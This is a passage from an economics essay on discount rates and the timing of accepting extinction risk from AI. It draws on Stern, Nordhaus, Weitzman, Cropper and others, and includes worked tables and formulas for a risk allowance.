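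Most people would refuse that trade. But the size of the sacrifice again depends heavily on η. With a δ of 0.1%, an η of 2 and growth at 2%, it falls to about 0.07% of a year's consumption, because the people after 2200 would be so rich that they'd hardly notice the wrinkle. The example is therefore clearer evidence against Stern's pair of values than against a near-zero δ. Nordhaus also argued more broadly that very low rates make present policy extremely sensitive to guesses about the distant future, where people know least, and this remains true with the higher η.

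### Where the experts and governments ended up

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 experts on the discount rate governments should use for safe long-term projects. The median answer was 2%, and more than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. An earlier version of the paper reported a mean of 2.27% and answers ranging from 0 to 10%, but over 90% of the experts would accept a rate between 1% and 3%. The median is much closer to Stern's 1.4% than to Nordhaus's 5.5%, although part of the difference from Nordhaus is that he was matching returns on risky capital, while the survey asked about a risk-free rate.

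On pure time preference, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. Most of the experts didn't simply apply the Ramsey rule, so their overall rates may not be the sum of its parts. A later survey led by Frikk Nesje (2023) put similar questions to philosophers. Its title, *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons*, is a fair summary. People can agree on the rate for climate policy without agreeing on δ, so the 2% doesn't show a consensus on how much a future person's life counts.

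Official rates vary more than the experts' consensus suggests. In the United States, guidance from 2003 set rates of 3% and 7% for agencies. The Biden administration replaced those with 2% in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to restore the older guidance. The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, has used a starting rate of 3.5% since 2003. Growth accounts for 2 percentage points of that rate, and time preference and an allowance for catastrophe together account for the other 1.5. For effects on health and life, the Treasury leaves out the growth component, so the rate starts at 1.5%.

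Nordhaus has moved as well, to a lower rate than he used in 2007. The 2023 version of DICE, which he and Lint Barrage published in 2024, explicitly accounts for the riskiness of returns and discounts climate investments at a little over 4% in the near term, still about twice the experts' median.

### Why uncertainty makes the rate fall over time

Someone who finds both Stern and Nordhaus plausible might split the difference and discount at 3.45% forever. That would be a mistake, because what multiplies a future benefit is the discount *factor*, and the average of two factors isn't the factor for the average rate. Here is what happens with equal confidence in 1.4% and 5.5%:

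| Years ahead | Factor at 1.4% | Factor at 5.5% | Average factor | Constant rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.00002 | 0.03 | 1.7% |

If the high discount rate is correct, a benefit two hundred years away is worth almost nothing today, and an even higher rate would make little difference. Almost all of the benefit's expected value therefore comes from the possibility that the low rate is correct. The effective rate falls toward the lowest rate that anyone takes seriously as the time horizon lengthens.

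Martin Weitzman set out this argument in 1998, and the economist Christian Gollier then found a puzzle in it. If a planner averages what an investment made today will yield, instead of what a future sum is worth today, the high-rate case dominates. Over a century, equal chances of 1.4% and 5.5% produce the same average payoff as a constant 4.8%, and the effective rate rises with time. In 2010 the two economists published a joint answer. In each case, the planner also has to count how much an extra dollar would be worth to the people who had it. Both methods then give the same rate, and it declines with time if the uncertainty is about a rate that will persist for a long time.

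The British Treasury's rules set the discount rate at 3.5% for the first thirty years and then lower it in steps, reaching 1% after three hundred years.

### Why a later planner may want to change the schedule

A risk allowance has a problem under declining rates that it doesn't have under a constant rate. In the logarithmic case, if the planner applies the average factors from the table, the best schedule uses 33% of the allowance in the first twenty years and 19% in the next twenty.

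Twenty years later, a new planner with the same opinions repeats the calculation. The years that were once twenty to forty years ahead are now immediate, so the high early rate applies to them. This planner wants to use 33% of what is left, or 22% of the original allowance, instead of the 19% in the old schedule. If planners revise every twenty years, people at the end of the century will inherit 13.5% of the allowance instead of the 19.7% originally scheduled. This happens even though every planner counts past risk and none resets the allowance, because each finds the near future more urgent than the previous planner expected.

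Economists call this *time inconsistency*. A planner could avoid it by continuing to use the original calculation. After twenty years, the two discount factors are 0.76 and 0.33, so a consistent planner would give the low rate a weight of 69% instead of 50%. But it would be odd to tell people in year 20 that they must favor Stern's rate when no one has found new evidence for it.

New evidence can give a planner good reason to revise the schedule. If twenty more years of evidence showed that 5.5% was the right rate after all, the planner should speed up and use two thirds of the remaining allowance in the following twenty years. A good plan would have allowed for that from the start. Wanting to revise the schedule is therefore a sign of weakness only when nothing new prompted the revision.

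Disagreement among planners can cause the same problem as one planner's uncertainty. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that a group whose members discount at different constant rates generally can't be consistent over time if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one member decide everything. A committee that included Stern and Nordhaus would have this problem even if both were certain of their discount rates.

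### What the two positions imply for AI

Both men's rates are easy to apply to AI's benefits measured in money, and Nordhaus's 5.5% favors using the allowance much faster than Stern's 1.4% does. But neither man chose his consumption discount rate to value a catastrophe that would end all later welfare, and there are good reasons not to use it for one.

One reason is that the Ramsey rate is used to value small increases in consumption for people who will exist anyway. Weitzman warned that even for climate change, unlikely, extreme outcomes fall outside this framework and require calculating expected welfare directly. He concluded that policy should focus less on smoothing consumption between generations and more on buying insurance against a ruinous catastrophe "that is difficult to compensate by ordinary savings."

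That phrase also explains why the opportunity-cost argument fails here. The growth of a dollar to $245 is a good reason to prefer investment to an inefficient emissions cut, because people in the next century can spend the money on sea walls. After an extinction, no one would be left to spend it. The market return on capital is relevant to how fast AI's ordinary economic benefits should arrive, but it can't measure the value of later people's survival.

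That leaves δ, so the division of the discount rate between δ and η, which hardly mattered in DICE, becomes very important. Suppose two planners both discount money at 6% and expect growth of 2%. One has a δ of 2% and an η of 2, and the other has a δ of zero and an η of 3. They would agree about almost any climate investment, but the first thinks that welfare a hundred years from now counts for 14% as much as welfare today, and the second thinks it counts in full. They could cooperate on carbon taxes for decades and still disagree about a 1% risk of extinction, because they put different values on nearly everything an early catastrophe would destroy. A government's choice of climate discount rate therefore doesn't determine how it should treat AI risk.

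Stern's δ favors waiting, while Nordhaus's favors taking more of the risk early. But Nordhaus's 1.5% has weaker support when applied to AI risk than it had in the climate debate. He defended it as part of a set of parameter values that reproduced market returns, and a set with a near-zero δ matched those returns equally well.

Stern's 0.1% rate also has a problem. If the allowance has to last forever, the logarithmic schedule at that rate leaves about 90% of it for people living more than a century from now, a result similar to Dasgupta's 97.5% saving rate. People alive today might go without treatments that AI could have helped discover so that their remote descendants, who will probably have much better medicine anyway, can take the risk instead. Many people who reject pure time preference in principle would be reluctant to accept that. They could respond by limiting the period the allowance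 covers or by giving some weight to special duties.

Special duties can justify using a fair amount of the allowance early. Suppose the allowance covers a century and welfare in the first fifty years counts double, because the people living then are mostly the present generation and its children. In the logarithmic case, society should use two thirds of the allowance in those fifty years. A constant δ of 1.5% gives nearly the same share, 68%. If the allowance covers three centuries, the double weight puts 29% of it in the first fifty years, while the constant rate puts 53% there. Someone who cares more about the living can therefore reach much the same schedule as Nordhaus for this century without agreeing that people in 2300 hardly count. But an early catastrophe would kill the living, so the double weight applies to their deaths as well as to the benefits they would get from new medicines.

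## Growth discounting, and why it does not shrink the loss from extinction

If consumption grows by 2% a year, the descendants of someone who consumes $40,000 today will consume about $109,000 in fifty years. With η at 2, an extra $1,000 would do them only as much good as $135 does now. The growth discount of 4% a year measures only how quickly extra consumption loses value as the amount people already have grows.

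Applying the same discount to everything those people consume reduces their $109,000 to about $14,700, a little over a third of what people consume today, as if their lives mattered less because they were richer. This wrongly values every dollar as if it were the last and least useful one. Their first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter and do them as much good as the same dollars do anyone else.

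Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, compares two ways of losing a million dollars of consumption over a lifetime. In the example, someone lives for 100 years on $50,000 a year and gets 100 units of welfare from each year. If they consume only $40,000 a year throughout their life, each year still brings 90 units, so they lose 10% of their welfare. If they instead die at 80, they lose 20%. The first loss is smaller because marginal utility diminishes, so the $10,000 they lose each year is the least useful part of their consumption, whereas dying early costs them all the welfare from 20 years.

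The philosopher Tarsney lists seven conditions for ηg to measure welfare correctly. One is that policy changes consumption only slightly and does not change the size of the population. Extinction clearly fails this condition. It removes all later welfare, so a planner should add up that welfare year by year and discount it at δ alone.

### The same loss in money

Cost-benefit analysts usually work in money, and the calculation gives the same answer if they do it properly. The money value of a year of life is the welfare it contains divided by the marginal utility of consumption, or u(c)/u′(c). *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts this value at around $250,000 for an average American, about six times a year's consumption.

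As people get richer, this value rises for two reasons. Marginal utility falls at a rate of ηg, so it takes more dollars to make up for the same loss of welfare. Each year of life also contains somewhat more welfare than before. If v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, the money value grows at

ηg + g/v

which is more than ηg as long as life is worth living. Discounting at δ + ηg then leaves a net rate of δ − g/v. With growth at 2% and v at 6, that is a third of a percentage point *below* δ, because the lives that extinction would cut off are getting better.

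Analysts understate the loss if they include growth in the discount rate but not in the value of life. With η at 2 and growth at 2%, the growth term divides a loss fifty years away by e², or about 7.4. If the analyst still values a year of life at $250,000 then, it counts for about $34,000 today, even with δ at zero. But the money value of a year of life should have risen by at least the same factor, to $1.85 million, which cancels the discount. With the welfare function that Jones uses, it rises to about $2 million, which counts for roughly $275,000 today.

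An analyst can avoid the error by leaving growth out of both places. The British Treasury does this for health because, according to the UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the wealth effect isn't relevant there. An analyst can also avoid it by converting to money only once. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) adds up a person's future welfare, discounted by about 1% a year, and then divides the total by today's marginal utility. The result is in present dollars, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the dollar value of a year of life in 2076.

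The evidence on what people will pay for safety fits this theory badly. With η at 2 and v at 6, a 10% rise in income should raise the value of life by a little over 20%. *Income elasticity of global values of a statistical life*, a meta-analysis of surveys from many countries, finds a rise of about 5.5% in richer countries and 10% in poorer ones, and studies of wages give similar figures. An analyst who used the 5.5% figure for the value of life but kept η at 2 in the discount rate would still discount a loss fifty years away by more than three quarters, even with no pure time preference.

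But that analyst would be using two incompatible values of η. In this theory, the 5.5% figure implies an η of about 0.4, which would reduce the growth term in the discount rate from 4% to 0.8%. The surveys are therefore a reason to doubt that η is as high as 2, or that one curve can describe both saving and attitudes to death, but not a reason to discount later welfare for growth.

### What the error does to timing

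Suppose δ is 1%, η is 2 and growth is 2%, so that r is 5%. To keep things simple, suppose also that humanity would otherwise last forever, with the same welfare every year. Extinction now would then destroy the equivalent of 100 years of present welfare, and a 1% risk of it would cost one year in expectation. Here is what the planner would save by putting that risk off for fifty years, first with the correct method and then with two versions of the error:

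| Method | Expected loss if the risk comes now | If it comes in year 50 | Saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount welfare at 1% | 1.00 years | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Treat today's loss as a fixed sum of money and discount it at 5% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Hold every later year at today's money value and discount it at 5% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The fixed-sum method greatly understates the harm from later risk and more than doubles the apparent gain from waiting. A planner who used it would leave too much of the allowance for later generations, believing that their extinction would be a smaller loss.

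The method in the last row has the opposite fault. It shrinks the loss at every date, including today, which makes an early catastrophe seem to destroy only a fifth of what it actually would. This understates the benefit of waiting, so the planner is likely to take the risk too soon. Anyone checking such a calculation needs to know both the discount rate and how the analyst calculated the present value of the loss.

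Growth discounting does properly affect when to launch a system, because it reduces the value of later benefits. If launching would bring a fixed amount of money, waiting fifty years cuts the value of that money by 92% but the loss from extinction by only 39%. The benefit per unit of expected loss falls by a factor of 7.4, which is a reason to launch early. The fixed-sum error cuts both by 92%, so the ratio stays the same and this reason disappears.

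The argument for haste applies only to benefits that should be discounted like consumption. If AI's main benefit is that people live longer, a planner should discount that benefit at δ too, because lower death rates and extinction risk are, as Jones points out, "in the same units." Nordhaus's δ is the right rate for medical benefits even by his own values. In the logarithmic schedule, switching to it from his consumption rate cuts the share of the allowance used in the first twenty years from two thirds to about a quarter.

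### The two effects of a higher η

For AI, a higher η, such as Nordhaus's 2 instead of Stern's 1, has two effects that pull in opposite directions.

With δ at 1.5% and growth at 2%, increasing η from 1 to 3 raises the consumption discount rate, r, from 3.5% to 7.5%. In the logarithmic depletion model, that raises the share of the allowance used in the first twenty years from 50% to 78%.

It also makes riches worth less compared with survival. Jones uses a welfare function that gives death a value of zero and makes a year of life today worth six years of consumption. From that function one can work out what a permanent tenfold rise in consumption would be worth, compared with staying at today's level forever:

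| η | Gain in yearly welfare | Highest extinction risk worth taking for it | Highest risk worth taking for unlimited riches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 28% | Anything short of certainty |
| 2 | 15% | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

When η is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. With η at 3, unlimited wealth would improve their lives by only about 8%. The discount rate does not affect the table, because the gain and the loss both start immediately and continue forever.

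The depletion model does not capture this second effect, since halving the value of every benefit would leave the model's schedule unchanged. Once the planner also counts what an early catastrophe would destroy, smaller benefits weaken the case for taking the risk early. An economist who argues for a high discount rate because η is high must therefore also accept that AI's riches justify taking less risk.

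In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use the same parameter for people's wish to smooth consumption over time and their willingness to accept existential risk, and warn that nobody knows how closely the two are related. It is doubtful that one parameter should represent both, because someone might save very little for retirement and still be horrified by a 5% chance of human extinction.

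### When growth depends on the schedule

So far g has been fixed at 2%. But AI may greatly change the growth rate, in which case g depends on when society takes the risk.

Growiec and Prettner assume that the economy grows by 1.75% a year if AI doesn't take over the main decisions, and consider rates from 5% to 40% if it does. They regard 20–30% as plausible because computing hardware has historically grown at about that pace. With an η of 1.5, the growth term is 45% a year at 30% growth, compared with 2.6% without the takeover. The 45% applies only if society takes the risk and survives it. These growth rates are speculative, but even at 5% growth the term would be 7.5%.

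This makes it impossible to value the change with a single discount rate. After ten years at 30%, consumption is about 20 times today's level, and after ten years at 1.75% it is 1.19 times. The difference is 18.9 years' worth of present consumption, received in year 10. With δ at zero and η at 1.5, its present value is:

- 14.5 years' worth at the discount rate for the slow path
- 0.2 at the rate for the fast path
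- 1.4 if one calculates the actual gain in welfare and converts it at today's marginal utility

Both rates treat the second and twentieth helpings as equally valuable. The first rate values both at what the second is worth, which overstates the gain about tenfold, while the other values both at what the twentieth is worth, which understates the gain by a factor of more than six. Averaging the two rates would give a better estimate only by luck.

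Climate economists have a partial solution to a milder form of the problem. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) recalculates the discount rate each year from economic growth after subtracting the damage already expected from warming. This works for valuing the harm from one more tonne of carbon, because one tonne barely alters the economy's path. It wouldn't help a planner decide whether to put the economy on a path of 30% growth, because the planner would need a discount rate to choose the path, and that rate would depend on the path chosen.

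The way out is to stop discounting money and compare total welfare along each path. For each schedule, the planner estimates consumption in every year, assuming that humanity survives, and converts it into welfare. The planner then multiplies each year's welfare by the chance of surviving until then, discounts it at δ and adds up the results:

W = ∫ e^(−δt) S(t) u(c(t)) dt

The best schedule is the one with the highest W. The discount factor no longer includes the growth term ηg because u already gives less weight to each extra unit of consumption, so including it would count diminishing marginal utility twice. Jones compares totals of this kind, as do Growiec and Prettner.

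To compare survival with extinction, the method requires a planner to decide how good life is compared with no life at all. The Ramsey rule avoids this judgment because discounting small sums requires knowing only how fast marginal utility falls. Jones infers the value of life from the money people accept for running small risks of death, but a small risk to one person may be a poor guide to the value of everyone's survival.

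The ordinary consumption discount rate, r, still works for small decisions that do not affect the growth rate or the risk of extinction. A regulator deciding whether a minor product should come out this year or next, for example, can discount its benefits at r.

### Catastrophes that leave people poorer

An AI catastrophe might wreck the economy without killing everyone. The survivors would be poorer than people today, so the growth term would be negative. If consumption fell by 3% a year for twenty years, an η of 2 would give a growth term of −6%. With δ at 1.5%, r would be −4.5%, and a dollar at the end of those twenty years would be worth about $2.50 now.

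Even here, an annual rate can mislead. Tarsney imagines giving a unit of consumption to someone fifty years from now or to someone a hundred years from now, each of whom will be half as rich as the giver. With η at 1, the unit does either of them twice as much good as it would do the giver. Its value depends on how poor the recipient is, not on the date, so it is the same for both people, even though the yearly discount rate is −1.4% for the first and −0.7% for the second.

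A small chance of collapse can affect the discount rate more than a large chance of growth. Suppose there is a 99% chance that consumption grows by 2% a year for fifty years and a 1% chance that it falls to a tenth of today's level. With η at 2 and δ at zero, an extra unit of consumption in fifty years is worth 0.135 units today in the first case and 100 in the second. The probability-weighted average is 1.13, so a unit certain to arrive in fifty years is worth more than a unit today, and the discount rate is slightly negative instead of the 4% it would be without the risk of collapse.

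Weitzman's dismal theorem takes this to its limit. If terrible outcomes are likely enough and consumption can approach zero, there is no limit to how much people should give up now for one guaranteed unit of consumption later. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that Weitzman blocked this result by adding a minimum level of consumption, labelled D for "death", and linking it to the value people put on their lives. Some minimum is clearly necessary, since the formula otherwise implies that a guaranteed crust of bread in the future could be worth more than everything people own today.

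An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable as survivors get poorer, but it is worth nothing if no one survives, so extinction can't be treated as the extreme case of this poverty. The negative growth term therefore favors things that would still work after a collapse, such as grain stores or seed banks. It does little to raise the value of AI's own economic benefits, which would arrive mainly if things went well and people were already rich.

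## What is lost by taking the risk early

The benefits-only model goes on counting AI's benefits after a catastrophe has killed everyone. To correct this, let u be the welfare people get each year without any AI risk, and b(h) the extra welfare that a hazard of h brings that year. People enjoy either only if they are still alive, so society should maximize

∫ e^(−δt) S(t)[u + b(h(t))] dt

with the yearly hazards summing to no more than B. Everything here is welfare, so the discount rate is δ. The derivations and worked figures based on this formula are calculations, not published results.

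### The price of a unit of hazard

Suppose society accepts a small extra slice of hazard in year t. It gains the slice times the marginal benefit, b′(h), and it pays in two ways. The slice might cause a catastrophe, which would destroy the *continuation value*, V, meaning the discounted welfare still to come if there is no catastrophe now. The slice also uses up some of the allowance, which people in another year could have used. On the best schedule, the gain just covers both:

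b′(h) = V + μe^(δt)/S

The *shadow price* of the allowance, μ, is how much total expected welfare, valued at the start, would rise if the ceiling were one unit higher. A unit of welfare in year t is worth e^(−δt) at the start, and people receive it only if they survive until then, which has probability S. Dividing μ by e^(−δt) and by S makes it comparable to a benefit enjoyed in year t. The resulting scarcity charge rises over time, much as the profit on a tonne of copper does in Hotelling's mine.

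Without a ceiling, μ is zero and only V remains. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study a planner who faces no ceiling and can give up consumption to make technology safer. The planner keeps cutting consumption until the welfare lost from the last cut equals the hazard that cut removes times V.

To see how large the two terms might be, take the case of slowly diminishing returns (θ = ½) and a 1% allowance that has to last forever. Suppose AI's benefits are such that a planner with a δ of 1.5% and no ceiling would accept a hazard of 0.1% a year to make everyone's lives 14% better. Welfare is in years of life at today's level:

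| | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from a 0.1% risk today | 1.00 years | 0.07 years |
| Scarcity charge on that risk | 0.06 years | 0.09 years |
| Total price | 1.06 years | 0.16 years |
| Allowance used in first 20 years | 0.9% | 35% |
| The same in the benefits-only model | 4% | 45% |
| Yearly hazard the planner would choose with no ceiling | 0.0005% | 0.1% |

Counting the loss slows both planners down. For the patient planner, nearly all of the price is the loss itself. The ceiling hardly matters, since even without it this planner would take about 2,000 years to use up 1%. For the less patient planner, more than half of the price is the scarcity charge, so the ceiling matters more than the loss.

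The size of AI's benefits now affects the schedule too, although halving them made no difference in the benefits-only model. If every benefit were half as large, the planner with a δ of 1.5% would use 26% of the allowance in the first twenty years instead of 35%.

### An earlier version of the problem

In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, Cropper (1976) studied this problem with nuclear waste and damage to the ozone layer in mind. In one of her models, a society mines a resource without knowing how much is in the ground. If the resource runs out, welfare falls to zero forever. Each tonne might be the last, so mining faster raises the hazard.

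With a known stock and a positive discount rate, the society would mine less every year. Cropper found that uncertainty adds a "conservation motive" to the formula, which makes mining fall more slowly and can even make it rise. The same motive appears in the AI model. There, the hazard falls over time only if

δb′(h) > u + b(h) − hb′(h)

The left side is what people lose by getting the benefit of one more unit of hazard a year later. The right side is mostly u, the welfare from the extra year of ordinary life they get before running the risk. If each tonne mined carries the same risk, Cropper's condition is the special case where u is zero, because all welfare comes from the resource.

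Cropper also considered a planner who limits the total chance of running out, which is very close to a risk allowance. She pointed out in a footnote that this limit turns the problem back into ordinary depletion of a known stock. But this planner maximizes discounted benefits without subtracting the expected loss from running out, the same loss that the benefits-only model omits.

In Cropper's model, a zero discount rate makes mining rise every year until the resource is gone. The generations just before it runs out therefore get more, and those afterwards get nothing. Cropper called this a "mixed blessing" for future generations.

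### Moving one risk to an earlier date

The order in which society takes its risks doesn't change its chance of surviving, which is e^(−B) if it uses the whole allowance. The order affects only how many good years come first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly argue that doing dangerous experiments sooner doesn't change the total chance of catastrophe, provided that running several at once doesn't make any of them riskier.

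Now take a single small risk, ε, that brings a one-off benefit, k, and move it from year t to an earlier year a. The benefit comes sooner, which gains

k(e^(−δa) − e^(−δt))

But a catastrophe would now also destroy the years between a and t, which costs

εu(e^(−δa) − e^(−δt))/δ

The bracket is the same in both, so moving the risk earlier is better only if k is greater than εu/δ, however many years it is moved.

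Suppose the risk is 0.1% and the benefit is worth half a year of present welfare. Here is what happens if society takes the risk today instead of in fifty years:

| δ | Benefit (k) | εu/δ | Net effect of taking it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 years | No limit | −0.05 years |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1 year | −0.024 |
| 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.067 years | +0.23 |

The break-even δ is 0.2%, so Stern's rate of pure time preference favors waiting and Nordhaus's favors going ahead.

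With a discount rate of zero, it is always better to take the risk later, because the benefit is worth the same whenever it comes and each year of delay is another year that people are certain to enjoy before they run the risk. But this is true every year, so a planner with no final date would keep waiting and never get the benefit.

### Why a risk worth taking is worth taking at once

The quantity εu/δ is also the entire expected loss from taking the risk today. So the test for taking it earlier, k > εu/δ, is the same as the test for taking it at all. If nothing changes over time, any risk worth taking is therefore worth taking immediately.

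For the planner with a δ of 0.1%, taking the risk today would leave society worse off by half a year of welfare. Waiting fifty years would reduce the net loss to 0.48 years, waiting five hundred would reduce it to 0.30, and never taking the risk would reduce it to zero. Waiting helps this planner only because taking the risk makes society worse off, so the best choice is to refuse it altogether.

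Of the three schedules for using a 1% risk allowance over a century, the late one lost the fewest expected years of survival. But a planner could have lost even fewer by not using the allowance, since a ceiling on risk doesn't require society to reach it. A very low δ is mainly a reason to take less risk, and only secondarily a reason to take the same risk later. In the worked example without a ceiling, the patient planner accepts about one two-hundredth as much hazard per year as the less patient one.

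Delay has more value when refusing the risk is impossible. Suppose another country will run the risk anyway, and a treaty could postpone it for fifty years but not prevent it. A planner with a low δ should want the treaty because the fifty years are a gain, even though the risk is still a bad one.

If a society finds some risk worthwhile, diminishing returns still give it a reason to spread that risk over many years. But if nothing else changes, the hazard on the best schedule falls over time at any positive δ. Putting the loss back into the model weakens the front-loading, sometimes by a lot, but doesn't reverse it.

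### Benefits that last

A one-off benefit is a poor description of much of what people hope for from AI. A cure goes on helping people for as long as anyone gets the disease. Suppose that taking a risk ε, and surviving, raises welfare in every later year by a proportion x. The risk then multiplies the expected value of the future by

(1 − ε)(1 + x)

and it is worth taking if this is above 1. A 1% risk has to improve life by slightly more than 1%, and a 10% risk by about 11%.

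As with the extinction risks that Jones's welfare function would justify, the discount rate does not affect whether this risk is worth taking, because a higher δ shrinks a permanent gain and a permanent loss equally. Even a planner with a δ of zero should take such a risk at once if it passes the test, since each year of delay is a year without the gain.

Many benefits last a long time but not forever. Suppose accepting a 0.1% risk of catastrophe raises welfare by 1% for a limited number of years. The gain has to last about seven years to justify the risk if δ is 1.5%, and about 105 years if δ is 0.1%.

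The years of benefit should be measured against what would have happened without taking the risk. If AI finds a cure in 2035 that medical researchers would otherwise have found in 2060, the benefit lasts twenty-five years, however long people use the cure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about economic growth. If welfare has a ceiling, as it does when η is above 1, faster growth mostly brings forward gains that people would have had eventually, while an existential catastrophe takes away everything after it.

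For someone with a low δ, the case for holding back therefore depends heavily on whether AI's benefits would have arrived anyway. A near-zero δ is a very strong reason to hold back if AI brings the medicine of 2060 forward to 2035, but no reason if AI offers something humanity could never get by a safer route. The difference matters less to people who discount at 1.5%. For them, a benefit that lasts twenty-five years is worth about 31% as much as a permanent one, compared with 2.5% at a δ of 0.1%.

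### What environmental economists found

Most of the economic work on catastrophes whose probability depends on policy is about the environment. *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (Clarke and Reed, 1994) studies a society whose pollution can raise the risk of an irreversible collapse. In these models, such a risk does not always make people more careful.

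*Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, by De Zeeuw and Zemel, explains how the risk of a catastrophe that would end everything affects pollution. If the hazard is fixed, cutting pollution does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, and people pollute more because they have less reason to look after a future they may not reach. If pollution raises the hazard, they also have a reason to pollute less, and either effect can be larger. Pollution weakens the reason to pollute less, because a dirtier future is worth less and people have less to lose.

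The answer is different if the catastrophe leaves survivors. In de Zeeuw and Zemel's own model, the catastrophe permanently increases the damage that pollution does, and the threat of it always leads to lower emissions. If the hazard rises steeply enough with pollution, people should emit even less before the catastrophe than after it, because they still have a chance of avoiding it.

*Endangered aquifers* (Tsur and Zemel, 2002) describes a similar split in managing natural resources. A coastal town that pumps too much groundwater may let in the sea and ruin its supply. This threat is usually a reason to pump more slowly, but sometimes a reason to pump faster, to get the water out before it is spoiled. Which applies depends partly on whether the town's pumping alone determines if seawater gets in, or outside events can also cause it. An AI allowance covers risk that society chooses to run,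 so the reason for care always applies, though its strength depends on V.

### Who pays for the loss

The planner in the formula counts a loss of V for each unit of hazard, but a company developing AI would bear only a small part of that loss. *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy* (Tsur and Zemel, 2008) studies the same problem with greenhouse gases. People in its unregulated economy know the chance of a climate catastrophe and consider it when they save, but they treat it as given and ignore the risk that their own emissions add. The paper's remedy is a "Pigouvian hazard tax" on emissions, equal to the harm done by the added hazard.

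The tax makes a very large difference in a growing economy. It rises until, at a finite date, people stop using fossil fuels altogether, and the hazard eventually disappears. Without the tax, emissions reach the highest profitable level and stay there. The difference is probably so large because clean energy is available at a fixed cost, which limits what anyone can save by burning fossil fuel, while the amount a catastrophe would destroy keeps growing.

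Their model has no ceiling on total hazard. A ceiling would make the tax unnecessary for controlling total risk, but it wouldn't correct the timing. Suppose a government divided a 1% allowance into permits that companies could buy, sell and save. Companies would have to pay for scarcity, because a permit used today can't be used or sold tomorrow. But they would still ignore most of V, so they would use the permits at roughly the benefits-only pace. In the worked example, that means using 45% in the first twenty years, when the best schedule uses 35%. To get the timing right, the government would need to add a tax or limit how many permits companies could use early.

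### An objection to adding up expected losses

Under the swap argument, a 0.1% chance of losing a thousand years of welfare is as bad as losing one year for certain. Many people would disagree. Zuber and co-authors (2014) compare this standard approach with one in which the planner is averse to risk in total welfare over time. Both can produce the same interest rates and behavior when pollution does no harm, but the risk-averse planner wants a much stricter policy once pollution raises the chance of collapse.

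This kind of risk aversion also affects timing. Suppose a planner with a δ of zero cares about a single century. Under the standard approach, a catastrophe in year 10 destroys ninety years and one in year 50 destroys fifty, so the early one is 1.8 times as bad. If the planner instead values each outcome by the logarithm of the number of years lived, the early catastrophe is 3.3 times as bad, because it leaves so few years. This gives the planner a reason to delay risk that doesn't come from δ. Anyone who thinks extinction in 2030 would be far worse than extinction in 2090 may be expressing this risk aversion rather than a low discount rate.

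### When δ affects timing separately

If nothing changes over time, δ can determine whether to take a one-off risk, but not whether to take a worthwhile one now or later. δ separately affects timing when something does change, for instance if the danger of launching a given system falls or the benefits grow.

Suppose the 0.1% risk would bring a one-off benefit worth 0.1 years of welfare today, and this benefit grows by 1% a year as people learn to make better use of AI. At a δ of 1.5%, taking the risk now is worthwhile, because the benefit exceeds the expected loss of 0.067 years of welfare, but waiting is better. Each year of delay reduces the present value of the benefit by δ minus the growth rate, or 0.5%, but secures another year of welfare before the risk. The best date is when the benefit reaches εu/(δ − 1%), or 0.2 years of welfare, after 69 years. At a δ of 2%, the best date is today.

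## Discounting for extinction when extinction is what the allowance limits

Stern set δ at 0.1% because humanity might be extinct by 2100, not because he thought people living then would matter less. That is a sensible reason to give distant welfare slightly less weight, but it becomes awkward when a government uses the same δ to decide how much extinction risk to accept, because δ already assumes a level of that risk.

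### How a hazard becomes a discount rate

Under a constant hazard of M a year, the chance that anyone is alive in year t is e^(−Mt), which is also the discount factor at a rate of M. A planner can therefore treat survival as certain and discount welfare at M instead. If the planner also has a pure time preference of δ, the two factors multiply to give e^(−(δ+M)t), so the rates add.

Because the two rates add, many economists use one symbol for their sum. Dasgupta (2006), commenting on Stern's review, called δ the "time/risk discount rate," though nearly all of Stern's δ was for risk.

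Extinction risk can be included in the discount rate only if the hazard is constant, a catastrophe would end all welfare, and the decision being evaluated doesn't affect the hazard. A flood barrier has no effect on the chance of an asteroid strike, so an engineer can include that chance in the discount rate and otherwise ignore it. A decision about how much AI risk to take fails the last condition because it changes the chance of extinction.

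### What a discount rate implies about survival

Anyone who justifies δ by the chance of extinction can check what it implies. A hazard of δ a year gives a probability of extinction within T years of

1 − e^(−δT)

Here are the results for some familiar rates:

| Rate, read as a yearly hazard | Extinction within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 2.0% | 9.5% |
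| 0.5% (the median expert) | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 26% | 78% |

The Stern Review conceded that a nearly 10% chance of extinction in a century seemed high. If the risk had always been 0.1% a year, humanity would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving even ten thousand years, and it has survived far longer. Stern could reply that nuclear weapons and engineered diseases have made the present more dangerous than the past.

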